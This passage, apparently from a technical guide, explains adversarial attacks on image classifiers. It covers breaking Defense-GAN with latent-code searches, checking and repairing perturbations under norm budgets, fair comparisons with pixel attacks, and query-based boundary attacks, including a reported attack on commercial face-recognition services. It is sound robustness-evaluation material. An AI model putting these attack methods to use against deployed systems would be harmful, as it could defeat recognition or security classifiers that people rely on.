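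A white-box attacker has to pass the gradient back through all 200 steps of the defence's search. Samangouei and colleagues thought this helped protect the classifier. In their tests, one classifier's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 94.7% to 98.8% when the defence used 200 steps instead of 25.

### The fall to 55%

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that such results can come from a defence that makes gradients useless but leaves adversarial examples in place. One warning sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation, since an attacker who can change the whole image should always succeed. The C&W attack had no distance limit in the original tests, yet it fooled the most vulnerable defended model on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%.

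They first searched the generator's codes with a fixed weight, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong. The search started from the code closest to the original and ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image. It always found a misclassified image, at 1.46 times the mean ℓ2 distance needed without the defence.

These images come from the generator, so a perfect defence would return them unchanged and the classifier would misclassify them. But the real defence finds only an approximate code, and the small difference was enough to make the attack fail.

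Their second attack changed pixels, using a straight-through gradient for the whole defence. With a penalty on the ℓ2 distance, this attack reduced accuracy to 55%. In a conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) listed Defense-GAN as a defence they had broken "only partially" and suggested it as a challenge for others.

A later attack by Chen, Xie and Zhu recovers the gradient by tracing the defence's search backwards. They report that it breaks Defense-GAN more effectively than the straight-through method.

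### The multiplier attack and the fall to 3%

*The Robust Manifold Defense* returned to the code search, replaced the fixed weight with a multiplier and prepared the image for the defence's errors. The attack solves

maximise the average of m(G(z) + σu) over random directions u,

subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂/784 ≤ 0.0051.

Here m is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the correct one, and each u has length 1. The added noise, of length σ, stands in for the difference between the attacker's image and the copy that Defense-GAN makes of it. It is not part of the image the attacker submits. The algorithm is:

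1. Find the code whose image is closest to x, and start there with λ = 1,000.
2. Decode the current code, add 100 different noise vectors to the image, and sum the 100 values of m.
3. Add λ(0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖₂/784) and take an ascent step in z, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.
4. Take a plain gradient step in λ with a learning rate of 10,000, which raises λ if the image is over the budget.
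5. After a set number of steps, restart from the same code, and finally keep the restart with the highest average m.

The attack was tested on all 10,000 MNIST test images, using two configurations of the defence. Both configurations pick the generated image closest to the input.

| Configuration of Defense-GAN | Gradient steps | Random starts | Noise length σ | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
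| Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Samangouei and colleagues | 200 | 10 | 1 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5 | 5% |

With only 200 steps, the defence's copy of an image varies more from run to run, so the attack needs more noise. The attack tries six noise lengths for each image, which gives it up to six chances to succeed.

The large learning rate for λ compensates for the division by 784. One step raises λ by about 13 at an ℓ2 distance of 5 and lowers it by about as much at a distance of 3. The starting weight of 1,000 is weak because the algorithm adds up 100 values of m. At that weight, moving the image one unit further away affects the objective only as much as a change of 0.013 in the average m. For one unit of distance to match a change of 1 in the average m, λ would have to rise to 78,400, which would take about 6,000 steps at a distance of 5. λ would rise faster if the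 image were further over the budget.

The published details leave some doubt about how strictly the attack enforces its bound. The appendix gives the starting multiplier as −1,000, which is probably the same weight under the opposite sign convention, used in the paper's face experiment. The formula requires a non-negative multiplier, but the pseudo-code doesn't stop it from falling below zero, and a negative multiplier would reward moving away from the original. The attack also chooses between restarts, which differ only in their random noise, by m alone, so it can select an image outside the budget.

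The paper says the finished images satisfy the constraint, so the experiment may have included a check that the pseudo-code omits. A list of the final distances would show whether the images satisfy the constraint.

### What the budget of 0.0051 means

The figure of 0.0051 comes from Athalye and colleagues, whose main text describes their measure as root-mean-square distortion "normalized by the total number of pixels". Several formulas could fit that description, and the budgets they imply vary by a factor of 28. The correct formula can be identified from their appendix, which gives the mean distance needed to fool the undefended classifier as 0.0019 per pixel and 1.45 without normalisation. The table shows how a distance of 1.45 would appear under each formula.

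| Reading | Budget in ℓ2 if the figure is 0.0051 | A distance of 1.45 would appear as |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance divided by 784 | 4.0 | 0.00185 |
| Mean squared error | 2.0 | 0.0027 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.14 | 0.052 |

Only the first reading matches 0.0019, allowing for rounding, so the budget is an ℓ2 distance of 4.0. This is also the literal meaning of the constraint in *The Robust Manifold Defense*.

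The comparison between 55% and 3% uses the same limit for both attacks, because Athalye and colleagues give 0.0051 as the maximum distance among their successful attacks. A footnote in the later paper describes it as the average distance in the earlier attack, which would make it a stricter limit when used as a maximum.

An ℓ2 distance of 4.0 is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. It is almost three times the mean distance that fooled the undefended classifier, and well above the 1.5 that *The Robust Manifold Defense* uses for adversarial training. But it is not clearly larger than the changes Defense-GAN was supposed to withstand, because Defense-GAN's original tests included ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 per pixel, which can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 8.4 over a whole digit.

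### When the digit itself changes

Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, object that a code search can stay within this budget and still turn one digit into another. Their example has an ℓ2 distance of 3.82, equivalent to changing about 15 pixels from black to white. A short pen stroke of that size can be enough to alter a digit. A classifier that reports the new digit is then correct, but the test counts its answer as an error.

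This objection is more serious for a code search than for a pixel attack. The generator has learned to draw digits, so moving the code towards another class can produce a convincing digit of that class. PGD with the same ℓ2 budget can spread its changes over the whole image, where they look more like noise.

Morlock and Wang ran the same attack on Defense-VAE, which replaces the GAN with a VAE trained to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. They also tested three versions of their own defence, MAD-VAE, which change how Defense-VAE is trained. They counted a digit as correctly classified only if the classifier was right for every noise length. Accuracy was 33.5% for Defense-VAE and between 27.3% and 32.9% for MAD-VAE, even though all three versions did better than Defense-VAE against six white-box pixel attacks. Morlock and Wang suggest that more of the images may have changed class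 under MAD-VAE, but they don't count how many did.

The same uncertainty affects the 3% result. The attack makes Defense-GAN assign a different label to almost every image, but some of those labels may be correct for the altered digit. To find out how many, people would have to label the finished images without seeing the originals. A smaller budget would also reduce the uncertainty. The fixed-weight search by Athalye and colleagues needed a mean distance of only about 2.1, but those images did not fool the real defence, so it is unclear how far the multiplier attack could reduce its distance and still succeed.

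### Pairs of generated faces

*The Robust Manifold Defense* also uses a multiplier to search for two codes at once, z and z′, whose generated images G(z) and G(z′) are close together but lead to very different classifier outputs. Neither image has to be close to a real photograph, so this attack has more freedom than one that starts from a fixed original.

Suppose a photograph and its altered copy are at most ε apart, and each lies within η of an image the generator can produce. By the triangle inequality, those two generated images are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier's output differs little between any two generated images within that distance of each other, no such photograph can be attacked successfully through the defence.

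The paper tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of celebrities. It set the limit at a mean squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value, equivalent to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.57 between the images. The search alternated between gradient steps on the codes and on the multiplier for 10,000 iterations, with much larger steps for the multiplier.

A pair counted as valid if its mean squared difference was below 0.0005, which allows an ℓ2 distance of about 2.48, or 58% more than the original limit. Under this looser rule, 93% of pairs were valid, and 57% of those received two different labels, so just over half of all pairs met both conditions. Even after 10,000 iterations, the multiplier had not brought every pair within the looser bound, so using a multiplier in an attack is not evidence that the results are feasible.

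The classifier was then trained on pairs found by a shorter, 500-step version of the search. When the full search ran again, every pair met the looser bound, but only 22% received different labels.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the original pairs defeated the complete defence. The text reports that none of them changed the label once the defence had replaced each image with its own generated copy, and attributes this to errors in that step. But a table in the appendix lists the defended classifier's accuracy under the same attack as 0%. The table may assume a perfect defence that returns generated images unchanged. If so, the 0% would describe the classifier's response to the pairs themselves.

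## Checking and repairing the finished example

A multiplier search can produce an image slightly outside the norm bound. Saving an image to a file can also push it outside the bound. The attacker therefore has to check each image in the form the target will receive, and repair it if necessary.

### The check in order

1. Save the image in the target's file format and at the size the target expects.
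2. Reload it with the same code that the target uses.
3. Measure the distance to the original for each image, in the stated norm and on the pixel scale that the budget refers to.
4. Confirm that every pixel value is a finite number in the valid range.
5. Run the target on the reloaded image and see whether the label is still wrong.

If an image fails the third or fourth step, the attacker repairs it and restarts from the first step, because saving the repaired image can change it again.

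An average distance can be within the budget even when some images exceed it. With a budget of 16/255, nine images at 12/255 and one at 40/255 average 14.8/255. Average PSNR has the same weakness, because even though a low value can prove that some images broke the bound, a high value can't prove that they all kept to it.

*run_attack.py*, a public script for testing attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, follows a similar order. It first checks that the file holds 10,000 images of the right shape with values between 0 and 255. It then checks the size of the changes, and if even one pixel in one image exceeds the budget by more than 0.0001, it stops without computing the classifier's accuracy. In the *mnist challenge*, where contestants attacked a secret model, the organisers ran a script of the same name on every submission.

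The CIFAR-10 script still accepts fractional pixel values, which an 8-bit file can't store. It would also accept an image containing NaN, the marker for an undefined number, because testing whether NaN exceeds a limit always returns "false". An unstable normalizing flow may produce NaNs.

Subtracting one 8-bit image from another can also give a wrong distance. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, 100 − 103 gives 253 and 0 − 200 gives 56, so the attacker should convert both images to signed or floating-point numbers before subtracting.

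It helps to keep the checking code separate from the attack. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations and found faults that stopped many of them from finding better solutions or running at all. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) reports the check in a useful way for an attack with several limits. For each method, it gives the number of violations, the largest excess over the average and per-pixel limits, and the largest excess beyond each end of the valid pixel range.

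### Rounding to 8 bits

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attacks compute with real numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) points out that converting a real-valued adversarial image to whole numbers and back changes it. Rounding to the nearest whole number moves each value by up to half a step, or 0.5/255.

With an 8-bit original and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each pixel's limits are whole numbers, so rounding a feasible value can't push it outside those limits. But Huang and Zhang's TREMBA experiments use a budget of 0.03125 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is 7.97/255. A pixel at that limit rounds to a change of 8 steps, or 0.03137, which exceeds the budget by 0.00012. This excess is small, but a check with a tolerance of 0.0001 would still reject the image. To comply strictly, the attacker has to stop at 7 steps, which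 leaves about 12% of the budget unused.

The leaderboard in the code repository *auto-attack* uses a budget of 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 models but 0.031, or about 7.9/255, for some. In images saved in 8 bits, a budget of 0.031 lets each pixel value change by only 7 steps instead of 8. Stating the budget as a whole number of steps avoids this discrepancy.

Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding. A pixel lowered by 8 steps from 100 should be 92, but floating-point error may make it 91.99999. Dropping the fraction then gives 91, a change of 9 steps.

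Under an ℓ2 bound, rounding errors add up over the image. A 256 × 256 colour image at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original typically ends up at about 3.04 after rounding. If the original is an 8-bit image, the attacker can instead round each change towards zero, so that a change of 5.7 levels becomes 5 and −5.7 becomes −5. This never increases any of the norms, but it slightly weakens the perturbation.

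Rounding can also restore the correct label. The risk is small for large perturbations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1. The risk is greater for attacks that search for the smallest successful change because, as *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains, they stop just past the boundary between two classes, and rounding sometimes moves the image back across it. In that paper's tests, C&W and an ℓ2 version of PGD failed with rounding in settings where they otherwise worked.

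Carlini and Wagner repair the example by searching among whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their tests. *DMS* (2024) uses the loss gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down. Either choice stays within an ℓ∞ budget that is a whole number of pixel steps, but under an ℓ2 budget the attacker has to measure the distance again after rounding.

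### Resizing and compression

Each pixel in a resized image is a weighted sum of pixels in the input. If the weights are wⱼ and the changes are δⱼ, the change in the resized pixel is

|Σ wⱼδⱼ| ≤ (Σ |wⱼ|)·max |δⱼ|.

Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area resizing use non-negative weights that sum to 1, so they can't enlarge an ℓ∞ difference. Bicubic resizing also uses negative weights, which keep edges sharp. A common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 halfway between two pixels. These sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 1.25. If the pixel changes have the same signs as the weights, a difference of 16/255 becomes 20/255 after resizing in one direction, or 25/255 after resizing both horizontally and vertically.

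An ℓ2 distance depends on image resolution even without negative weights. Doubling the width and height by repeating pixels makes four copies of every change, which doubles the ℓ2 distance and leaves the ℓ∞ distance unchanged. An ℓ2 budget therefore needs a stated resolution.

The attacker should process the original and altered images the same way before comparing them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, measured how much common processing changes an image without any attack. Shrinking each side to three-quarters of its length and applying JPEG compression at quality 75 gave an average PSNR of 34.33 dB, equivalent to an RMSE of about 4.9/255. If only the altered image went through these steps, they would use more than half of a budget of 8/255.

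If the target resizes images, that step is part of the target, so the attacker measures the distance on the submitted file and tests the label after the resizing.

Compression can also weaken an attack. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested changes meant to stop face-recognition systems from matching a photograph. The success rate of MI-FGSM, a pixel attack with momentum, fell from 55.9% at JPEG quality 100 to 28.7% at quality 30. The success rate of an attack with a separate limit for each pixel fell only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Unaltered photographs had a success rate of zero under the same compression, so compression alone didn't cause the successes. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* also criticises an earlier test protocol for processing the whole image and using inherited decision thresholds. A realistic reload has to reproduce the target's cropping and thresholds as well as its file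 format.

### Budgets on other scales and in other norms

Many networks take pixel values on a scale other than 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues give their VAEs images on a scale from −1 to 1, where every difference is twice as large. A budget of 16/255, about 0.063, should become 0.125 on this scale. An attacker who leaves it at 0.063 allows only half the intended change.

Classifiers often take standardised inputs, made by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation, s. An ℓ∞ budget of ε then becomes ε/s in each colour channel. ImageNet models commonly use s near 0.225, so 8/255 becomes about 0.139. An attacker who forgets this conversion and limits standardised changes to 8/255 can change the original pixels by only 1.8/255, so the attack will look weak. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) defines its budgets on the raw scale from 0 to 1 and converts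 them when the model takes standardised inputs.

A distance in one norm gives only a range for the distance in another. For n pixel values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n·‖δ‖∞.

For a 256 × 256 colour image and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, an ℓ2 distance above 27.8 proves that the image breaks the budget, and one below 0.063 proves that it doesn't. Between these values, the ℓ2 distance isn't enough to tell whether the image breaks the budget. Dividing a distance by the number of pixels can also cause confusion, as the disputed 0.0051 budget for Defense-GAN showed, so the attacker should state the formula as well as the figure.

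### Three repairs

Suppose one pixel has changed by 24/255 under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows this pixel and three others, in units of 1/255.

| Repair | Changes |
|---|---|
| None | 24, 15, −9, 6 |
| Clip each pixel | 16, 15, −9, 6 |
| Shrink the whole perturbation | 16, 10, −6, 4 |

Clipping reduces the change only at the first pixel, while shrinking multiplies every change by two thirds. Clipping always leaves each pixel's change at least as large as shrinking does, so it usually preserves more of the attack's effect. Shrinking keeps the relative sizes of the changes.

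The third repair moves the code back towards its start, z₀. The attacker decodes z₀ + t(z − z₀) for smaller and smaller values of t until the image is feasible. In the two-pixel example, with z = 0.4 and a budget of 0.1, the repairs give these results:

| Repair | Image | Loss | In the decoder's range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each pixel | (0.6, 0.60) | 0.30 | no |
| Shrink the whole perturbation | (0.6, 0.58) | 0.26 | no |
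| Move the code back to 0.2 | (0.6, 0.54) | 0.18 | yes |

Moving the code back lowers the loss, so it is worth doing only if the image must stay in the decoder's range. It can fail with a VAE whose reconstruction of the original already breaks the bound, because there may be no image along the path back that satisfies the bound. Difference decoding avoids this failure because t = 0 always returns the original. In a linear subspace centred on the original, moving the code back is the same as shrinking the perturbation.

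### Clipping to valid pixel values

Clipping to the valid range never increases the distance to a valid original. The original value is at most 1, so lowering an altered value from above 1 to 1 brings it closer. The same argument applies to values below 0. Since no pixel moves further from its original value, none of the norms can increase.

Under an ℓ2 bound, the attacker should clip the image to the valid range first, then shrink the perturbation only if it still exceeds the bound. Shrinking can't make the image invalid again, because it moves each value towards its original, which is valid.

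Clipping may also leave part of an ℓ2 budget unused. Suppose the original is (0.9, 0.5), the perturbation raises both pixels equally and the ℓ2 budget is 0.2. Ordinary scaling raises each pixel by 0.141, but clipping to a maximum of 1 limits the first change to 0.1 and reduces the perturbation's length to 0.173. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, compute the scale at which the perturbation has exactly the permitted length after clipping. In this example, that scale raises the second pixel by 0.173 while the first change stays at 0.1, which uses the full 0.2. Their method sorts the pixels by the scale at which each reaches its limit, so it finds the right scale without trial and error.

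### Counting successes after the repair

A repair can undo the misclassification. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) describes an extreme case. An attack fooled an ImageNet classifier on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were outside the range from 0 to 255, and clipping them reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping during the search didn't help either.

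Modas and colleagues expect clipping to valid values to matter much less for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which usually make small changes to almost every pixel. Clipping to a norm bound may still do harm when a code search has pushed a large share of the pixels past that bound.

Suppose 90 of 100 attacked images fool the target, but 20 of those 90 break the bound. If 8 of the 20 stop fooling the target after repair, the success rate is 82%. Counting before the repair would give 90%, and leaving the 20 images out of both totals would give 87.5%. Without a repair, the attacker should count all 20 as failures, for a success rate of 70%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests counting out-of-bound images as failures for attacks that have no built-in bound, provided the evaluator states the bound used.

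Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that the success rate rises with the budget. LTA's results were nearly constant, so they would have failed this check.

### Common symptoms

Recording the distance and the label after decoding, after the repair and after reloading shows at which step a problem begins. The table lists likely causes and remedies.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
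|---|---|---|
| No movement | saturated tanh; stalled gradients from clipping; steps too small in pixels | shrink the raw outputs; use a straight-through gradient; measure the pixel change per step and enlarge it |
| Steady excess | penalty too weak; reconstruction already outside the bound; budget on the wrong scale | raise the weight or adapt it; use difference decoding; convert the budget |
| Oscillating excess | steps too long near a hinge's kink; multiplier without enough curvature; penalty on only the largest pixel change | shorten the steps; add a quadratic term; penalise each pixel's excess separately |
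| Success lost on reload | rounding, compression or different resizing; image too close to the class boundary | include the target's processing in the search; choose the direction of rounding from the gradient; require a larger margin |

Shrinking can also restart a pixel search that has stalled at its limits. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes a search for one perturbation that works on many images and changes each pixel value by at most 10 intensity levels. Once pixels reach that limit, clipping cancels further updates. When the share of pixels at the limit stops growing noticeably, the method halves the whole perturbation, which keeps its pattern and lets the pixels change again.

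## Comparing the result with input-space attacks

The success rate of a search over latent codes means little without the rate that a pixel attack achieves within the same budget. On a white-box target, a perfect pixel search would succeed at least as often as a perfect code search, because it can reach every image that the decoder can produce. For query and transfer attacks, only an experiment can show which succeeds more often.

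### The inclusion argument

For a given original, norm and budget, the feasible decoded images are a subset of all feasible images. A maximum over a subset can't exceed the maximum over the whole set:

max L(x′) over feasible decoded images ≤ max L(x′) over all feasible images.

The best code search can therefore match the best pixel search on a white-box target but never beat it. In the two-pixel example, the maximum is 0.18 for the code search and 0.30 for the pixel search. A better decoder can narrow this gap.

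Any image a code search can produce within the norm budget is also available to a pixel attack, so the best possible pixel attack would succeed at least as often. Suppose a code search fools a model on 45 of 100 images and PGD fools it on 40, under the same budget. PGD must have missed an adversarial example for at least five images, so its success rate understates the model's vulnerability. To estimate that vulnerability more accurately, an evaluator should count an image as broken if either attack succeeds on it.

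If a code search beats a pixel search on a white-box target, either the pixel search was poorly optimised or the code search exceeded the budget. Poor optimisation probably explains the code search's lead on Defense-GAN, where the pixel attack had only a rough gradient for the defence. The code search exceeded the budget when the two-pixel penalty had a weight of 4.

Projection can also make a code search look better than its decoder allows. Clipping the decoded image raised the two-pixel loss from 0.18 to 0.30 by moving the image outside the decoder's range. The clipped image is a valid adversarial example, but its loss only matches the pixel search's and is not evidence about the images the decoder can produce.

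A simple test for a weak baseline is to start PGD from the code search's final image and keep the best image found, including the starting one. PGD then does at least as well as the code search. In the example, one step of size 0.1 from (0.6, 0.54) reaches (0.6, 0.6). If PGD does much better from this start than from the original image, the decoder has supplied a useful starting point, and the PGD baseline needed more restarts or steps.

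### Why query counts and transfer are different

The inclusion argument compares the best images in two sets but doesn't account for how hard they are to find. With a limited number of queries, a search over a small set may find a good image while a search over all pixels has made little progress.

In a transfer attack, the attacker maximises the surrogate's loss, which may lower the target's loss. Suppose the two-pixel loss, δ₁ + 2δ₂, belongs to the surrogate and the target's loss is 2δ₁ − δ₂. The best pixel change for the surrogate, (0.1, 0.1), gives the target a loss of 0.10, while the best decoded change for the surrogate, (0.1, 0.04), gives it 0.16. The code search does better on the target because the decoder kept it from fitting the surrogate as closely. An attacker with the target's weights would choose (0.1, −0.1), for a loss of 0.30, so the inclusion argument still holds for the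 target.

### A fair test

1. Use the same originals, resolution, norm and ε for every attack, and count successes only after repairing and reloading the images.
2. Choose a pixel baseline designed for the setting.
3. Allow each attack the same number of queries or classifier gradients.
4. State what the decoder's training required, including images, labels, other classifiers and computing time.
5. Repeat the attack with a fixed low-frequency basis in place of the decoder, keeping the number of variables and everything else the same.
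6. Report the success rates for clean images and for reconstructions without an attack.

| Setting | Pixel baseline | Quantity to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | AutoAttack, plus PGD started from the code search's result | gradients of the target |
| Queries that return scores | Square attack or NES on pixels | queries to the target |
| Queries that return only a label | HopSkipJump, described below | queries to the target |
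| Transfer | a recent transfer attack with the same surrogate and image transformations | gradients of the surrogate |

The Square attack is a strong baseline. Mahmood and Rathbun report that it succeeded about as often as white-box PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it leaves every pixel value it modifies ε above or below the original, except where clipping to the valid range reduces the change, so it uses nearly the whole budget.

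LTA computes four classifier gradients in each of its 150 steps, or 600 per image, so comparing attacks by step count can understate the difference in gradient computations. Shaar and colleagues ran the competing attacks at their recommended settings instead of matching LTA's gradient count.

The fixed basis in step 5 can be the lowest DCT frequencies or a small grid of changes enlarged to the size of the image. If the fixed-basis attack does better than the pixel attack, the improvement comes from smoothness and the smaller number of variables. Only a further improvement when the decoder replaces the fixed basis is evidence that learning the representation helped.

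### White-box comparisons

Ordinary classifiers are often so easy to fool that we can't tell from a white-box comparison which attack is stronger. LTA and the pixel attacks P2FA and GI-FGSM all succeeded on every image against LTA's ResNet-50 surrogate, and a third pixel attack, ANDA, succeeded on 99.9%.

Attacks that minimise the distance avoid this ceiling. C&W could have returned any image that Čermák and Adam's code search found, so by the inclusion argument it should find closer examples than the code search, as it did on MNIST.

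Attack success rates can also differ on adversarially trained models. On the defended CIFAR-10 models, white-box PGD succeeded somewhat more often than AdvFlow at the same budget, but part of the gap comes from AdvFlow's weaker access, since it used only the models' outputs. A direct test would compare AutoAttack with a white-box search over the same flow's latent codes.

### AutoZOOM and the value of a trained decoder

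*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) describes a query attack that adds D(c) to the original image, where c is a short code and D is one of two decoders. One decoder comes from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct unlabelled images. The other, which serves as a fixed-basis control, enlarges a small image by bilinear interpolation and needs no training.

AutoZOOM estimates the gradient by moving the code a short distance β in a random direction u and measuring the change in the objective f:

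ĝ = b·(f(c + βu) − f(c))/β · u,

where b is a scaling factor. It uses one random direction per step until it first succeeds, then averages over several directions to reduce the distance. The objective is the squared ℓ2 distance plus λ times the attack loss, so there is no hard bound. The attack multiplies λ by 10 at regular intervals while it has never succeeded and halves it after a success.

The table gives the mean number of queries for targeted attacks with a starting λ of 10. The last two columns count queries until the image is also within a distance limit that Tu and colleagues chose for each dataset.

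| Dataset | First success, bilinear | First success, autoencoder | Within the limit, bilinear | Within the limit, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 612 | 510 | 4,729 | 4,855 |
| CIFAR-10 | 624 | 259 | 835 | 991 |
| ImageNet | 14,229 | 13,525 | 15,064 | 14,915 |

On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder needs less than half as many queries as bilinear enlargement to reach a first success, but its first successful images are about 27% further from the originals. When both must also meet the distance limit, bilinear enlargement needs fewer queries. This order reverses if the weight λ starts at 1, where the autoencoder needs 346 queries to meet the limit and the bilinear version needs 1,006.

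On ImageNet, the trained decoder needs only 5% fewer queries than the bilinear one to reach a first success, and 1% fewer to meet the limit. The test used 50 images, so these savings could easily be due to chance. Reducing the number of variables matters far more, since the attack without either decoder did not succeed within 200,000 queries. Tu and colleagues recommend the bilinear version as the practical choice for testing models.

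The reported reduction in queries of more than 99% on ImageNet is relative to ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. ZOO used the same bilinear enlargement and needed 2.2 million queries, so most of the reduction comes from the random-direction estimate rather than the autoencoder.

The distance limits are hard to convert into an ℓ2 norm bound because the measure Tu and colleagues use, "per-pixel" ℓ2 distortion, can be read in two ways. Their ImageNet limit is 0.0002. For a 299 × 299 colour image, this means an ℓ2 distance of about 54 if they divided the distance by the number of values, or about 7.3 if they used the mean squared error.

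### When an autoencoder does worse than pixels

When Huang and Zhang tested TREMBA, they compared AutoZOOM with NES applied to pixels. They removed AutoZOOM's rule for choosing the number of samples per step so that all attacks used the same number. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries, with the same budgets and penalty for failures as in the TREMBA comparison.

| Target | NES on pixels | AutoZOOM |
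|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG19, any wrong label | 100% / 924 | 94.18% / 5,184 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2, any wrong label | 99.86% / 872 | 95.38% / 4,213 |
| ImageNet, VGG19, "tench" | 94.86% / 12,283 | 25.80% / 40,195 |
| MNIST, ConvNet1 | 97.88% / 4,380 | 93.39% / 5,874 |
| MNIST, ConvNet2 | 90.32% / 5,428 | 91.21% / 2,645 |
| CIFAR-10, defended ResNeXt | 32.17% / 24,521 | 33.70% / 14,870 |
| ImageNet, defended ResNeXt-101 | 29.72% / 26,526 | 38.75% / 14,605 |

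On ordinary ImageNet models, the autoencoder makes the attack worse. Even AutoZOOM's successful attacks on VGG19 took about 2,400 queries on average, compared with 924 for NES, so the penalty for failures doesn't explain the result. An autoencoder learns the directions in which images vary, which may differ from the directions a classifier is sensitive to.

The order reverses on adversarially trained models. On the defended ImageNet model, AutoZOOM's successful attacks took about 4,000 queries on average, against 10,200 for NES, and AutoZOOM succeeded more often. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM's low-frequency changes work better against defended models than ordinary ones. Adversarial training may make a model much less sensitive to pixel noise, so that smoother changes fool it more easily. Testing AutoZOOM's bilinear decoder on the same defended models would have shown whether smoothness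 alone was enough.

### Boundary attacks that sample through a projection

When the target returns only a label, an attacker can search along the boundary between two classes. HopSkipJump starts from an image that already has the chosen wrong label and moves it towards the original. Each round has three steps:

1. Add 100 small random perturbations to the current image and query the label of each result.
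2. Average the perturbations, reversing the sign of those that lose the wrong label. This estimates the direction that leads further into the wrong class.
3. Step in that direction, then use a binary search along the line to the original to return to the boundary.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, change only the sampling, by drawing the perturbations from a subspace. They derive how well the estimate aligns with the true gradient. If the perturbations are very small and perpendicular to one another, the expected cosine between the two is

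c·ρ·√(B/n),

where B is the number of queries, n is the number of directions in the subspace, and c is a constant between 0.64 and 1. The factor ρ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, divided by the gradient's full length.

With all 150,528 pixel values and 100 queries, the cosine is only about 0.02. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth as many directions had a ρ of 0.5. This doubles the cosine to about 0.04, since √16 × 0.5 = 2. (The paper gives about 0.06, but its own formula allows at most 0.052.)

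Under the formula, a subspace helps only if its share of the gradient's squared length, ρ², exceeds its share of the dimensions. Here the shares are 25% and 6.25%. A random subspace has equal shares on average, so it brings no benefit, however small it is.

Li and colleagues tested three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. One consists of small images enlarged by bilinear interpolation, another consists of low DCT frequencies, and the third was learned by PCA on about 280,000 image gradients from five other classifiers. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it brought the mean squared error (MSE) from the original image down to a given threshold.

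| MSE limit | Queries | HopSkipJump on pixels | Bilinear | DCT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces clearly beat pixel sampling, but the learned one has no advantage over the fixed ones. Each test used 50 pairs of images, so most of the differences between subspaces amount to one to three images. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few to find the best components in 150,528 dimensions. A small improvement would still have to justify the extra computation of gradients on five classifiers.

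This comparison keeps the number of queries and the distance equal. An MSE of 0.001 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 12.3, about the same as changing every value by 8/255, though it doesn't limit the largest change to any single value. The final perturbation may lie outside the subspace because it still contains part of the difference between the starting image and the original. That part shrinks only when the binary search moves the whole image towards the original.

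Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, which accept only 8-bit images. Rounding alters the small perturbations used to estimate the gradient, so they rounded each image before sending it and averaged the changes that remained after rounding. On Face++, the images made by sampling in pixel space still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries. Those made by sampling in a subspace were closer to the original and had smoother changes. These are single examples and do not show how often the attack succeeds.

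NonLinear-BA, one of the label-only attacks in Mahmood and Rathbun's survey, replaces the linear subspace with a nonlinear projection. PSBA, cited in the review *SoK* (2023), combines a projection with a progressive change of scale. A nonlinear decoder multiplies the gradient estimate by JJᵀ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, which biases the estimate towards directions that the decoder amplifies. An orthonormal basis avoids this bias, so a nonlinear projection has to capture enough additional gradient to make up for it. A bilinear or DCT basis is again the natural control.

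### Transfer to adversarially trained models

The same question about smoothness applies to the transfer results, because LTA's perturbations were mostly low-frequency and fooled adversarially trained models more often than any competing attack did.

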